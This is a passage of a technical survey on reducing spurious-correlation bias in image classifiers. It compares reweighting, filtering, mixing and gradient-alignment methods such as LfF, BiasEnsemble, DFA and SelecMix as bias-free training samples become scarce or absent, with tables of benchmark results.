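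where $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is one fixed weight for every image in $E$. An image is either in the set or not, and nothing that happens in the second run changes this. In a comparison in Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.7% to 81.5%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.1%. On BFFHQ with 0.5% bias-free faces it made no real difference, scoring 56.1% on bias-free test faces against 55.9% for plain training.

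The quality of the error set limits how much upweighting can help. *Precision* is the share of selected images that are bias-free, and *recall* is the share of all bias-free images that are selected. Suppose that in the running example at 0.5%, the first network misclassifies 40 of the 50 bias-free images and 400 of the 9,950 bias-aligned ones. Recall is then 80%, but precision is only 9%. With $\lambda = 50$, bias-free images have about 6% of the total weight. Increasing $\lambda$ moves this share towards 9% but never past it, because the 400 bias-aligned images in the set gain weight at the same rate.

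### Making the biased model more reliable

Even with generalised cross-entropy, the biased model learns something about the core feature from the bias-free images in its training data. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) measured how this affects the second network. They used true bias labels to remove bias-free images from the biased model's training data, but not from the second network's. They trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy on Colored MNIST, at a bias-free ratio of 1%. The second network scored 58.5% when the biased model's data kept all its bias-free images, and 81.6% when 80% of them were removed. Removing 80% of the bias-aligned images as well lowered the score to 63.2%, because the biased model needs many of these to learn the bias well.

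Their method, BiasEnsemble, tries to remove the same images without bias labels. It trains five networks from different random starting points with generalised cross-entropy, each for 1,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for the full training run. Each network that gives an image's label a probability of at least 0.99 counts as one vote that the image is bias-aligned. Images with three or more votes form the training set for the biased model. The second network still trains on all the images, and the biased model supplies a weight for each one, including those it never trained on.

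The method uses five networks because one bias attribute can have several visible parts. On BFFHQ, where the bias is gender, heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction showed that one network relied mostly on the lips and mouth and another on the eyes and eyebrows. On Dogs and Cats, the standard deviation of results between runs was 6.6 points with a single network and 1.1 points with five.

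The table gives the results at a bias-free ratio of 1%. BAR is Nam and colleagues' set of action photographs, used here with 14 bias-free training images.

| Dataset | Bias-aligned images kept for the biased model | Bias-free images kept | Accuracy, LfF | Accuracy, LfF with BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.96% | 1.4% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| BFFHQ | 92.2% | 24.4% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
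| Dogs and Cats | 88.6% | 9.5% | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| BAR | 98.4% | 51.4% | 70.2% | 73.4% |

These are each run's best accuracies on the test set, so a practitioner should expect lower figures for both methods, and the comparison between the columns is more informative. The filter works almost perfectly on synthetic colours and much less well on photographs, yet accuracy improves on all four datasets. The gain seems to come from removing images rather than from using several networks. When Lee and colleagues averaged five biased models trained on the unfiltered data, accuracy on Colored MNIST was 66.7%, ten points below LfF with one biased model.

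If a filter leaves a quarter of the bias-free faces in the training set, the biased model can still memorise them. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore et al., 2025) avoids this by training the biased model only on generated images. It first trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the biased training set with the class labels. If 95% of the waterbirds in that set are over water, most of the generated waterbirds will be too. The method generates 1,000 images per class to train the biased model, which then classifies the real training images. Because it wasn't trained on any of them, it can't have memorised the rare bias-free ones.

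Ciranni and colleagues use the result in two ways. The first puts the new biased model, with its weights frozen, into the LfF formula. On Waterbirds this gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.6%, against a published figure of 78.0% for ordinary LfF and 91.4% for group DRO with true bias labels. On bias-free BFFHQ faces it scored 70.9%, against 63.0% for LfF. The second turns the biased model's errors into guessed bias labels and runs group DRO on them. An image counts as bias-free if the biased model misclassifies it and its loss is well above average, by three standard deviations in the main experiments. This version reached 90.8% on Waterbirds and 74.7% on BFFHQ. Without the loss condition, it scored 71.4% on BFFHQ, where only 0.5% of the training faces are bias-free and images wrongly counted as bias-free do more damage.

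The paper reports that the biased model identifies bias-aligned and bias-free samples with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. If those figures are averages over all training images, they are weak evidence, because labeling every image bias-aligned would score 95% on Waterbirds and 99.5% on BFFHQ. The final accuracies are better evidence, as is a test on CIFAR-10 with no planted bias. In that test, the full procedure scored 84.2% and plain training 83.3%, which suggests that the procedure does not reduce accuracy when there is no bias to correct.

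Training the generator takes a lot of computation. On BFFHQ it took about 14 hours on one data-centre graphics card, even with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Ciranni and colleagues also expect the generator to produce poorer images when the training set is very small.

### Other signs that a sample is bias-free

All of these methods look at the loss or the errors of a biased model. The same signal also picks out mislabelled images: a landbird over land with the label "waterbird" looks, to a network that relies on the background, exactly like a waterbird over land. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) takes this resemblance as its starting point and borrows a tool for finding wrong labels. The *self-influence* of a training sample is roughly how much the loss on that sample would rise if the network had trained without it. A standard approximation is

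$$\nabla\ell(x,y)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(x,y),$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the sample's loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. A red 0 has low self-influence because hundreds of other red zeros support the same prediction. A green 0 has to support its own. The method computes the score on a network that has trained only briefly and still relies on the bias, then uses the highest-scoring samples to fine-tune a biased classifier. Genuinely mislabelled samples will also score high, and nothing in the score separates them from bias-free ones.

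Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for the same lack of support at the end of training, when the loss is near zero on every sample and no longer helps to find the bias-free ones. A network classifies most Waterbirds pictures by a rule that thousands of pictures share, but fits the exceptions one by one. Predictions for these exceptions should change more easily when the picture is altered. The test blurs each training picture enough to remove fine detail but keep the overall layout and colour, then records whether the predicted class changes. It needs two predictions per picture, but doesn't require bias labels or a decision about when to stop training.

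Blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the pictures in each of the two rare, bias-free groups, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because bias-aligned pictures are far more common, only 169 of the 462 flagged pictures were bias-free, a precision of 36.6%. Kumar then retrained the network, drawing flagged and unflagged pictures of each class equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he balanced the true groups the same way.

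Kumar argues that the false alarms do little harm, but judging by his counts, they probably explain a good part of the remaining gap. Under his sampling scheme, bias-free pictures make up about 26% of the waterbirds drawn and 18% of the landbirds, where true labels would give 50% for both. Accuracy on landbirds over water, the class with more false alarms, rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% with true labels. If the flagging rates stayed the same at a bias-free ratio of 0.5%, precision would be about 5%. The experiment shows that the signal exists, but it covers only one dataset, one random seed and one strength of blur, so the signal may not hold more widely. It also includes no direct comparison with other detection methods.

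A bias-free picture can also be hard to classify because of an unusual background or an unusual bird. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* separates these two causes. It trains a biased model in rounds, and after each round gives every sample the weight $\exp(-\ell/m)$, where $\ell$ is its loss and $m$ is the median loss. A sample with zero loss gets a weight of 1, one at the median gets 0.37, and one at five times the median gets less than 0.01. The method then freezes this model and trains a second network, adding the second network's outputs to the logarithms of the biased model's probabilities before computing the loss. If the biased model already predicts the right class from the background with near certainty, the sum is right from the start and the second network learns almost nothing, so it learns mainly from samples where the background doesn't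 predict the class.

Each sample has two scores, its average loss under the biased model and its average loss under the second network. The method groups the samples by how their loss under the biased model changed during training, draws first from the high-loss group, and fills any remaining places from the other group according to the second score. It then discards the rest of the data and runs plain training on the selected 10%, with the classes balanced.

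| Dataset | Plain training, all data | Highest-error 10% | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| Colored MNIST (0.5% bias-free) | 56.6% | 52.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 35.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 28.5% | 84.3% |

All figures are worst-group accuracies. The middle column shows a simple alternative that keeps the samples with the largest prediction errors, measured by the common EL2N score. It does nearly as well as the full method on Waterbirds, but far worse than plain training on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, two other photographic benchmarks. High error is therefore a good sign of a bias-free sample on some datasets but not others, and success on Waterbirds alone is weak evidence for a detection method. The Waterbirds baseline of 81.2% is also far above the 57% to 73% that plain training reaches in other papers, so the gain of about 11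 points isn't comparable with the gains in those papers.

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, use guessed bias labels to choose which parts of a network to switch off, rather than to retrain it. Their method, BISE, starts after plain training and keeps all the network's weights fixed. For the small network in their digit experiments, it learns 240 on-off settings instead of 531,210 weights. The objective combines the classification loss, with every group weighted equally, and a penalty on whatever information an auxiliary classifier can still extract about the bias attribute.

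Both terms need bias labels. De Moura Matos and colleagues replace these by training a copy of the network for one pass through the data and using its predicted class as the bias label. On CelebA, this raised accuracy from 76.5% to 87.5%, close to the 89.7% BISE reached with true bias labels.

In BISE's most striking result, which used true labels, accuracy on a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds and a bias-free ratio of 0.3% rose from 66.1% to 90.8%, or to 88.3% without a validation set to choose the best mask. This shows that a network that relies mostly on colour can still contain a usable shape classifier. At a ratio of 0.1%, the network no longer contained one. Plain training scored 10.0% and BISE 15.7%, and accuracy reached 60.5% only after further training of the remaining weights. Reweighting also accounts for most of BISE's gain. At a ratio of 1%, the method scored 96.0%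 with reweighting alone and 91.1% with the information penalty alone, compared with 88.9% for the original network.

### Mixing and swapping to get more out of each sample

Giving an image more weight adds no new content, and a network can still memorise the image. Several methods therefore combine the bias-free images they find with the plentiful bias-aligned ones to create more varied training samples.

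Disentangled feature augmentation (DFA, which some papers call DisEnt) does this with the network's internal features instead of the images. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. Two encoders turn each image into two lists of numbers, one meant for the core feature and one for the bias attribute. Each of two classifiers takes both lists as input. The bias classifier trains with generalised cross-entropy and updates only the bias encoder. The core classifier trains with the LfF weights and updates only the core encoder.

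After the two encoders have had time to specialise, DFA shuffles the bias lists among the images in a batch. The core list of a red 0 may then be paired with the bias list of a green 1, which amounts to a green 0 made from two bias-aligned images. The core classifier should predict 0 for this pair, and the bias classifier should predict 1. The bias-free images matter less in the shuffle than in the step before it, where their high weights train the core encoder to ignore colour. If the encoders fail to separate digit from colour, the shuffled lists carry the wrong content and the new samples are mislabelled.

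BiaSwap (Kim, Lee and Choo, 2021) ranks the training images by how well a biased classifier handles them and splits them into likely bias-aligned and likely bias-free. An image-translation network then transfers the appearance of a bias-free image to a bias-aligned one, guided by a map of the regions that the biased classifier relies on. For example, it takes the green from a green 0 and applies it to a red 0 in different handwriting. The new image keeps the core feature of the bias-aligned image but has the unusual value of the bias attribute. One bias-free image can be used to alter many bias-aligned ones, so shapes that had appeared only in red now appear in other colours.

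*SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) needs no image generator. It uses mixup, an older technique that blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. Random pairs would mostly join two bias-aligned images, so SelecMix chooses pairs that contradict the bias. They either share a class but differ in the bias attribute, such as a red 0 and a green 0, or share the bias attribute but differ in class, such as a red 0 and a red 1. In both examples, one of the two images is bias-free. An auxiliary model, trained to rely on the bias, measures how similar two images are in the bias attribute. SelecMix blends whole images, so it doesn't have to identify which part of an image is the bias, but the blended images look unlike anything in the test set.

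*Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* (2024) applies a similar idea to small training sets, where even a moderate proportion of bias-free samples amounts to only a few images. It combines bias-aligned and bias-free samples into hybrids, so that content from one bias-free image appears in several new ones.

All of these methods inherit the errors of the biased model that chooses the donors or sets the weights. In their BiasEnsemble experiments, Lee and colleagues compared DFA and LfF under the same conditions at a bias-free ratio of 1%. DFA did better on Colored MNIST (80.0% against 76.8%) but worse on BFFHQ (66.0% against 69.2%) and on Dogs and Cats (65.7% against 71.7%). Adding BiasEnsemble's filter raised DFA's results to 73.5% on BFFHQ and 80.7% on Dogs and Cats. On these two photo datasets, improving the biased model helped more than swapping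 features did.

### How long to train, where to set the threshold and how much weight to give

A practitioner must first decide how long to train the biased model. If training is too short, the model also misclassifies many bias-aligned images, which lowers precision. If it is too long, the model memorises the bias-free images, which lowers recall. According to Ciranni and colleagues, this memorisation can happen within very few passes through the data. Just Train Twice is the most sensitive to training length because it uses ordinary cross-entropy and takes its error set from a single point in training. BiasEnsemble used 1,000 steps on each of four datasets. LfF trains the biased model to the end and relies on generalised cross-entropy to delay memorisation. Using synthetic images mostly avoids the problem, and Ciranni and colleagues trained on them for 50 to 100 passes. Kumar's blur test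 needs a fully trained network, and his preliminary results suggest that it works less well on networks from earlier in training.

The right threshold depends on what the selection is for. In BiasEnsemble, the selected images train the biased model, so losing bias-aligned ones is harmful. A stricter vote left only 2.3% of the bias-free BFFHQ faces in the training set, but it also removed 43% of the bias-aligned faces, and accuracy fell from 75.1% to 70.0%. The probability threshold mattered less, since any value from 0.9 to 0.999 gave between 72.3% and 75.1% on BFFHQ, always above LfF alone. When the selected images get extra weight, mistaking bias-aligned images for bias-free ones is the larger concern, and it grows as the bias-free ratio falls.

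The weight depends on what the practitioner wants to balance. In the running example with 0.5% bias-free samples, the factor of 199 only equalises the total weights of the bias-free and bias-aligned samples. Giving all 100 groups equal weight, as BISE does, takes a factor of 1,791, because ninety of the groups are bias-free. Fifty images then account for 90% of the loss, and any image wrongly selected as bias-free gets the same large weight.

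Han and colleagues derive a weight from an explicit goal, which is to minimise the larger of two average losses, one over the bias-aligned samples and one over the bias-free samples. As long as the bias-free loss is the larger, this means drawing each sample in proportion to the probability that it is bias-free. They estimate that probability as one minus the biased model's probability $p_i$ for the correct label, which gives the sampling rate

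$$r_i = \frac{1-p_i}{\sum_j (1-p_j)}.$$

The formula has no separate weight to tune, but it is sensitive to how confident the biased model is. In the running example at 0.5%, with $p = 0.01$ for bias-free images, a third of all draws are bias-free if bias-aligned images have $p = 0.99$. The share rises to 83% if bias-aligned images have $p = 0.999$, although the biased model classifies exactly the same images correctly. Han and colleagues therefore include a temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and its value has to be chosen somehow.

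Their ablations also show that the score depends heavily on how the second network is initialised and on data augmentation, not only on the weight. The derivation assumes that bias-free samples have the larger loss, which is not true of an untrained network, so they start the second network from the biased model. On bias-free BFFHQ faces the full method scored 76.8%. Starting from an ordinary pretrained network instead, it scored 55.6%, about the same as plain training. Kumar and Liu and colleagues don't start from the biased model and still report large gains, so this step may be essential only for this way of sampling. Removing random crops, rotations and colour changes from the full method lowered its score to 63.4%. That 13-point drop, on a dataset with 96 bias-free training faces, is larger than most of the differences between weighting schemes.

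## How reweighting and mixing methods fail as bias-free samples disappear

Learning from Failure (LfF) helps most when bias-free samples are scarce, but it does not help when there are none. Jung and colleagues compared LfF with plain training and with DFA, which swaps features between images, at five bias-free ratios. They measured accuracy on a balanced test set.

| Bias-free ratio | Colored MNIST, plain | Colored MNIST, LfF | Colored MNIST, DFA | Corrupted CIFAR-10, plain | Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10, DFA |
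|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 41.1% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| 2% | 69.3% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 29.5% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1% | 56.0% | 79.8% | 75.5% | 24.1% | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| 0.5% | 39.1% | 66.5% | 62.1% | 20.9% | 25.6% | 28.6% |
| 0% | 12.5% | 13.2% | 11.7% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 18.8% |

On Colored MNIST, LfF's lead over plain training grows from nothing when 5% of training samples are bias-free to 27 points at 0.5%, because plain training loses accuracy faster. At 0%, the lead disappears and both networks have close to 10% accuracy. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the lead peaks at 8.5 points at 2% and shrinks at lower ratios. No method can reliably succeed at 0% without outside information, but the losses begin well above that ratio. Four things go wrong, and the running example of 10,000 images in ten classes gives a rough idea of their size.

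### False alarms

Suppose a detector flags 90% of the bias-free images and, by mistake, 5% of the bias-aligned ones. If $r$ is the bias-free ratio, the share of its flags that are right (its precision) is

$$\frac{0.9\,r}{0.9\,r + 0.05\,(1-r)}.$$

| Bias-free ratio | Bias-free images flagged | Bias-aligned images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
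| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 0% |

The detector has the same error rates in every row, and only the share of bias-free images changes. When that share is 0.5%, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45% for half of the images it flags to be bias-free.

Real detectors can be much better than this one, but their precision still falls. The detector in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses two biased models trained from different random starting points. Both models learn from an image only if both classify it confidently. If only one is confident, that model takes a step to unlearn the image, which it may have memorised. The detector then averages the two models' outputs over all of training.

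On Corrupted CIFAR-10, this detector caught between 92% and 95% of the bias-free images at every ratio, and the published figures imply a false-alarm rate between 0.13% and 0.19%. Yet precision fell from 96.3% at a ratio of 5% to 76.0% at 0.5%. On Waterbirds, at a ratio of 5%, precision was 77.7% and the implied false-alarm rate was about 1%. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same on a version of Waterbirds with a ratio of 0.5%, only about a quarter of the images it flagged would be bias-free.

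On Colored MNIST, by contrast, the two-model detector's precision stayed above 99% at every ratio, so false alarms explain little of what goes wrong with it. Missed samples can still matter with a weaker detector. At a ratio of 2%, with the threshold set so that nearly every flagged sample was bias-free, a biased model trained as in LfF found 23% of the bias-free digits, while the two-model detector found 85%.

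### A few images carry half the loss

Correct flags do not solve the problem of small numbers. With balancing weights, the bias-free images together count as much as all the bias-aligned ones. A standard way to measure how far such weights concentrate the loss on a few samples is the *effective sample size*. It is the number of equally weighted samples whose average loss would be as noisy as the weighted average. For weights $w_i$ and $N$ training samples, balancing gives

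$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = 4r(1-r)N.$$

If the bias-free and bias-aligned images get equal total weight, the effective sample size in the running example is 1,900 at a bias-free ratio of 5%, 396 at 1% and 199 at 0.5%. At low ratios this is about four for each bias-free image, so the thousands of bias-aligned images hardly reduce the noise. Weighting all 100 groups equally gives each bias-free image 1,791 times the weight of a bias-aligned one at 0.5%, and the effective sample size falls to about 62.

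The formula describes noise in the loss, not how much a network can learn. A network can still learn strokes and outlines from bias-aligned images, so a training set with 199 effective samples isn't equivalent to one of 199 images. But the noise does affect individual training steps. Jung and colleagues trained on BFFHQ in batches of 64. At a ratio of 0.5%, about 73% of random batches of that size contain no bias-free face, so most steps reinforce the bias and an occasional step strongly counteracts it.

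LfF and DFA compute a weight for each image from its losses, but they don't balance the total weight of the bias-free images against that of the other images. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, Jung and colleagues found that DFA gave a smaller share of its total weight to bias-free images as the proportion of those images fell, and its accuracy fell too. They conclude that DFA puts too little emphasis on these images.

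Some of that fall occurs simply because there are fewer bias-free samples. In the earlier LfF example, reducing them from 5% to 0.5% of the training set lowers their share of the total weight from about two thirds to a sixth, even though each sample's weight stays the same. We therefore can't tell from this measurement whether DFA also became worse at recognising bias-free images.

### The network memorises the rare images

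A large network can classify 50 unusual images correctly by memorising each one, and giving those images extra weight speeds this up. Zhao and colleagues tracked this memorisation by measuring the gradient of each image's loss with respect to the network's outputs. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of this gradient is $2-2p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A memorised image has $p$ close to 1, so its gradient is almost zero, whatever its weight.

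In the running example at 0.5%, each bias-free image has a weight of 199. If the network has memorised those 50 images ($p = 0.999$) and gives the bias-aligned images $p = 0.95$, the bias-aligned images contribute 50 times as much to the gradient in total. The weights balance the two kinds of image at the start of training, when $p$ is similar for all of them, but not after memorisation.

The accuracy curves fit this account. With fixed balancing weights based on flags from Zhao and colleagues' detector, accuracy on Colored MNIST rose quickly in the first passes through the data and then declined. The table compares the last pass with the best one, which they picked by test accuracy.

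| Bias-free ratio | Best pass | Last pass | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.8% | 87.7% | 4.1 points |
| 2% | 88.6% | 79.6% | 9.0 points |
| 1% | 84.2% | 67.4% | 16.8 points |

With true bias labels at a ratio of 2%, accuracy still fell by almost the same amount, from 87.9% to 79.2%, so wrong flags do not explain the decline.

Two studies looked for memorisation inside the network. *FairDropout* (2025) counted how many neurons must be switched off to change the prediction for a training example. The number was lower for examples from the minority group, such as blond men. Switching off the neurons most critical to these examples also reduced worst-group training accuracy less than switching off those critical to examples from other groups. This suggests that the neurons are specific to individual images rather than part of a rule shared by the whole group. *Uncovering Memorization Effect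 in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found a small set of neurons that strongly affects accuracy on minority training examples but hardly affects accuracy on the majority. It attributes the poor test accuracy on minority examples to this fragile fit.

### Mixing methods run out of donors

Mixing and swapping should make memorisation harder, since each bias-free image contributes to many new ones. But the new images can only combine features already present in the originals. At a ratio of 0.5%, each class in the running example has five bias-free images, which on average cover about four of the nine unusual colours. BiaSwap could apply those four colours to all the handwriting in the class, but it has no example of the class in the other five colours.

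BiaSwap can do well with few donors when the bias is simple. On Colored MNIST, it scored 85.3% at a ratio of 2% and 85.8% at 0.5%, according to results Jung and colleagues quote from the BiaSwap paper. LfF lost 16 points over the same range. Corrupted CIFAR-10 was harder, and BiaSwap's score fell from 35.3% to 29.1%, about the same as DFA. The BiaSwap figures come from a different set of experiments, so the trend within each dataset is more reliable than the comparison with LfF.

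When 0% of the training samples are bias-free, BiaSwap has no bias-free image from which to take a colour. SelecMix similarly lacks the pairs it needs, because no pair contradicts the bias when bias and label are completely correlated. Its auxiliary model still ranks the available pairs, so the method runs without warning and blends, say, a dark red zero with a pale red zero.

DFA also depends on bias-free images, even though it can swap features between two bias-aligned ones. Its core encoder learns to ignore colour by training on bias-free images, which are highly weighted. Without them, the "core" features of a red 0 can include its redness, and the classifier can keep using colour after the swap.

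### Eight methods at complete correlation

In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) retrained eight existing methods, including plain training, on data with no bias-free samples. They selected each network by its accuracy on a random 20% of the training set, which also had no bias-free samples. Besides the methods already introduced, they included SoftCon, which uses contrastive learning, DeNetDM, which exploits differences in network depth, and BiasAdv, which creates adversarially altered images. Each cell gives accuracy on bias-free test images first, then on bias-aligned ones.

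| Method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs and Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.6 / 100.0 | 38.0 / 99.3 | 20.0 / 97.3 | 21.7 / 95.1 |
| LfF | 1.1 / 100.0 | 39.5 / 97.9 | 30.4 / 83.5 | 39.9 / 83.5 |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 0.7 / 100.0 | 34.2 / 90.5 | 40.1 / 71.6 | 63.1 / 48.4 |
| SoftCon | 0.1 / 100.0 | 39.4 / 99.3 | 23.6 / 97.8 | 25.7 / 95.0 |
| DeNetDM | 0.0 / 100.0 | 49.1 / 99.1 | 17.0 / 95.4 | 21.7 / 94.8 |
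| DFA | 0.8 / 100.0 | 35.1 / 98.0 | 23.8 / 91.2 | 38.0 / 90.5 |
| SelecMix | 2.2 / 99.9 | 39.2 / 92.2 | 32.4 / 72.3 | 54.7 / 84.2 |
| BiasAdv | 2.9 / 100.0 | 40.7 / 99.1 | 15.4 / 95.1 | 23.6 / 94.0 |

Random guessing would score 50% on the three two-class datasets, and only two of the bias-free accuracies on those datasets are higher, both on Waterbirds. The higher of the two is 63.1%, from LfF with BiasEnsemble. That is nearly three times the bias-free accuracy of plain training, but the method classifies fewer than half of the images that fit the bias, such as a gull over the sea, correctly.

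Adding the two accuracies in each pair helps to interpret them. If two classes are equally common in the test set, a classifier that uses only the bias attribute gains on one kind of image exactly what it loses on the other, so the sum is 100. Any excess comes from something else in the image. On Dogs and Cats the sum is 117 for plain training, 112 for LfF with BiasEnsemble and 105 for SelecMix. Both methods raised accuracy on bias-free animals, but they seem to have done so by weakening or scrambling the use of fur colour, not by improving recognition of the animals.

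False alarms are a likely explanation. When every training image is bias-aligned, the images hardest for the biased model are waterbirds on water that looks a little like land, perhaps a pond among trees, and landbirds on land that looks a little like water. LfF gives these images high weights and typical ones low weights. In the reweighted data, the background therefore predicts the class much less reliably and may even suggest the wrong one. BiasEnsemble strengthens this effect by making the biased model rely more heavily on the background.

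Seo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the pattern across datasets supports it. Nearly every zero in Colored MNIST is plainly red, so there are few borderline images to flag, and reweighting left both accuracies almost unchanged.

SelecMix on Waterbirds is the exception to the general failure, scoring 54.7% on bias-free images and 84.2% on bias-aligned ones. It may have reduced reliance on the background by blending different backgrounds. However, landbirds far outnumber waterbirds in the original dataset, and if they also do in this test set, a tendency to answer "landbird" could raise both figures. When Seo and colleagues instead selected the network that did best on bias-free test images, SelecMix scored 83.7% on those and 27.9% on bias-aligned ones, so it was mostly using the background in reverse. SelecMix did not repeat the gain on Dogs and Cats.

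The two papers report very different results for SoftCon. Jung and colleagues report 34.1% on a balanced Colored MNIST test set at 0%, which would mean roughly 27% on bias-free digits if SoftCon classified nearly all the bias-aligned ones correctly. Seo and colleagues report 0.1%. SoftCon requires knowledge of the bias type, and the gap may come from how each team supplied it.

### How far better training can delay the failure

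Memorisation is partly a fault of fixed weights, and Zhao and colleagues offer a remedy, *gradient alignment*. In each batch it multiplies the loss of the bias-aligned images by

$$c = \frac{\sum_{\text{bias-free}} (1-p)}{\gamma \sum_{\text{bias-aligned}} (1-p)},$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant between about 1 and 2. With $\gamma = 1$ the two kinds of image always pull equally hard in total. As the network memorises the bias-free images, the numerator shrinks and the method turns down the bias-aligned images to match, so they can't take over late in training.

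Zhao and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST with very few bias-free digits, using true bias labels for both weighting methods.

| Bias-free images (ratio) | Plain training | Fixed balancing weights | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 (0.3%) | 32.8% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| 60 (0.1%) | 18.3% | 27.3% | 60.0% |
| 30 (0.05%) | 14.1% | 22.9% | 53.9% |

With three bias-free images per digit, gradient alignment was more than twice as accurate as fixed weights. Ordinary reweighting therefore misses much of the usable information in the images at these ratios, at least when the bias is as simple as colour. Delaying gradient alignment also lowered accuracy. At a ratio of 2%, a network trained on bias-aligned digits alone for 100 passes and then with gradient alignment for another 100 reached 80.9%, compared with 89.1% for gradient alignment throughout.

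Using the true labels excludes false alarms, though. In a set of 60,000 images with 30 bias-free ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.15%, about what the detector had on Corrupted CIFAR-10, would produce 90 wrong flags. With no bias-free images, the numerator of $c$ is zero, so the bias-aligned images get no weight and the method has nothing to learn from. If a detector flags images anyway, the method will balance the training set against those false alarms. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe gradient alignment as not applicable to completely biased data.

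Chou and Hoang (2026) report a more surprising result in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of five whole numbers below 20. The label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the bias attribute is whether the largest number is odd or even. They varied how often the label and the bias attribute agreed in training, then tested on 2,048 sequences where the two disagree. They counted a run as a success if the network at some point classified all the test sequences correctly.

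For networks with two layers and two attention heads, none of 30 runs succeeded when the bias attribute agreed with the label half the time and so carried no information about it. At 70% agreement 13 runs succeeded, and at 90% agreement 23 did. Chou and Hoang call their explanation *shortcut saturation*. The network quickly learns the bias attribute, after which the samples that fit it contribute little to the gradient and most of the gradient comes from the misclassified exceptions. At 90% agreement, the gradient from the exceptions was eventually about 17 times as large as the gradient from the other samples. A network with spare capacity can then learn the true rule in addition to the shortcut.

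This complicates the advice to balance everything, but it doesn't solve the problem of extremely scarce bias-free samples. The lowest bias-free ratio in these experiments was 10%, or about 1,600 exceptions, which is far too many to count as rare here. The balanced networks also failed for a different reason from a biased image classifier, since they never learned the difficult sum rule at all. On an easier version with numbers below 11, networks of the same size succeeded in every run even with balanced data. Smaller networks with one layer and one head did better with balanced data on the original task, succeeding in 10 of 30 runs compared with none at 90% agreement. At complete correlation, the mechanism can't work because the bias attribute explains every sample, so the loss is close to zero everywhere and no exceptions remain to pull the network away from the bias.

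### Why a stronger correlation favours the bias

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a theoretical reason to expect the opposite trend in general. They analyse linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters, such as red zeros and green zeros. The analysis breaks the network's output into separate features and assigns each an eigenvalue, a number that sets how fast the network learns it. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and all at distance 1 from the origin. If a cluster holds a share $\pi$ of the data and $s$ is the average variance within clusters, the feature that points towards that cluster has

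$$\text{learning speed} \propto s + \pi, \qquad \text{final weight in the output} = \frac{\pi}{s+\pi}.$$

In an example with two equally common classes, each class has one bias-aligned and one bias-free cluster, and the scatter within clusters is $s = 0.1$. At a bias-free ratio of 5%, the network learns the bias-aligned feature 4.6 times as fast as the bias-free one and gives it about four times the final weight. At 0.5%, it learns the bias-aligned feature 5.8 times as fast and gives it 34 times the weight. The bias-aligned feature hardly changes as the ratio falls, but the bias-free feature nearly disappears from the trained network, and at 0% its weight is exactly zero. The scatter matters because with $s = 0$ even a tiny cluster would get full weight.

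Lim and colleagues tested the effect of cluster spread by training a small nonlinear network on four clusters of points in a plane. Putting a larger share of the data in the bias-aligned clusters tilted the boundary between the classes towards those clusters when the points were widely scattered, but did not move it when they were tightly packed. Their image experiments bear less directly on the bias-free ratio. A ResNet-18 learned labels reflecting the bias more easily than the true labels on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a patch in the corner of handwritten digit images became easier to learn as it grew larger.

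For complete correlation, Zhao and colleagues recommend looking at methods that stop a network from learning only the easier features, such as SD, which penalises large outputs. Lim and colleagues' theory casts doubt on SD. They prove that as its penalty grows, a linear network approaches the same balance of features as one trained with squared error, and that balance still favours the larger clusters. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Colored MNIST at a ratio of 0.5%, SD scored 42.4% and plain training scored 45.4%.

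### What a practitioner would see

The easiest check is to look at the flagged images. A random sample of 50 images flagged by the example detector would contain about 24 bias-free images at a ratio of 5%, four at 0.5% and none at 0%. If 8% of all flagged images were bias-free, a sample of 50 would contain none only about 1% of the time, so finding none is good evidence of a serious shortage. The check needs someone who can recognise the bias attribute on sight, which is easier for a background than for a subtle difference in lighting.

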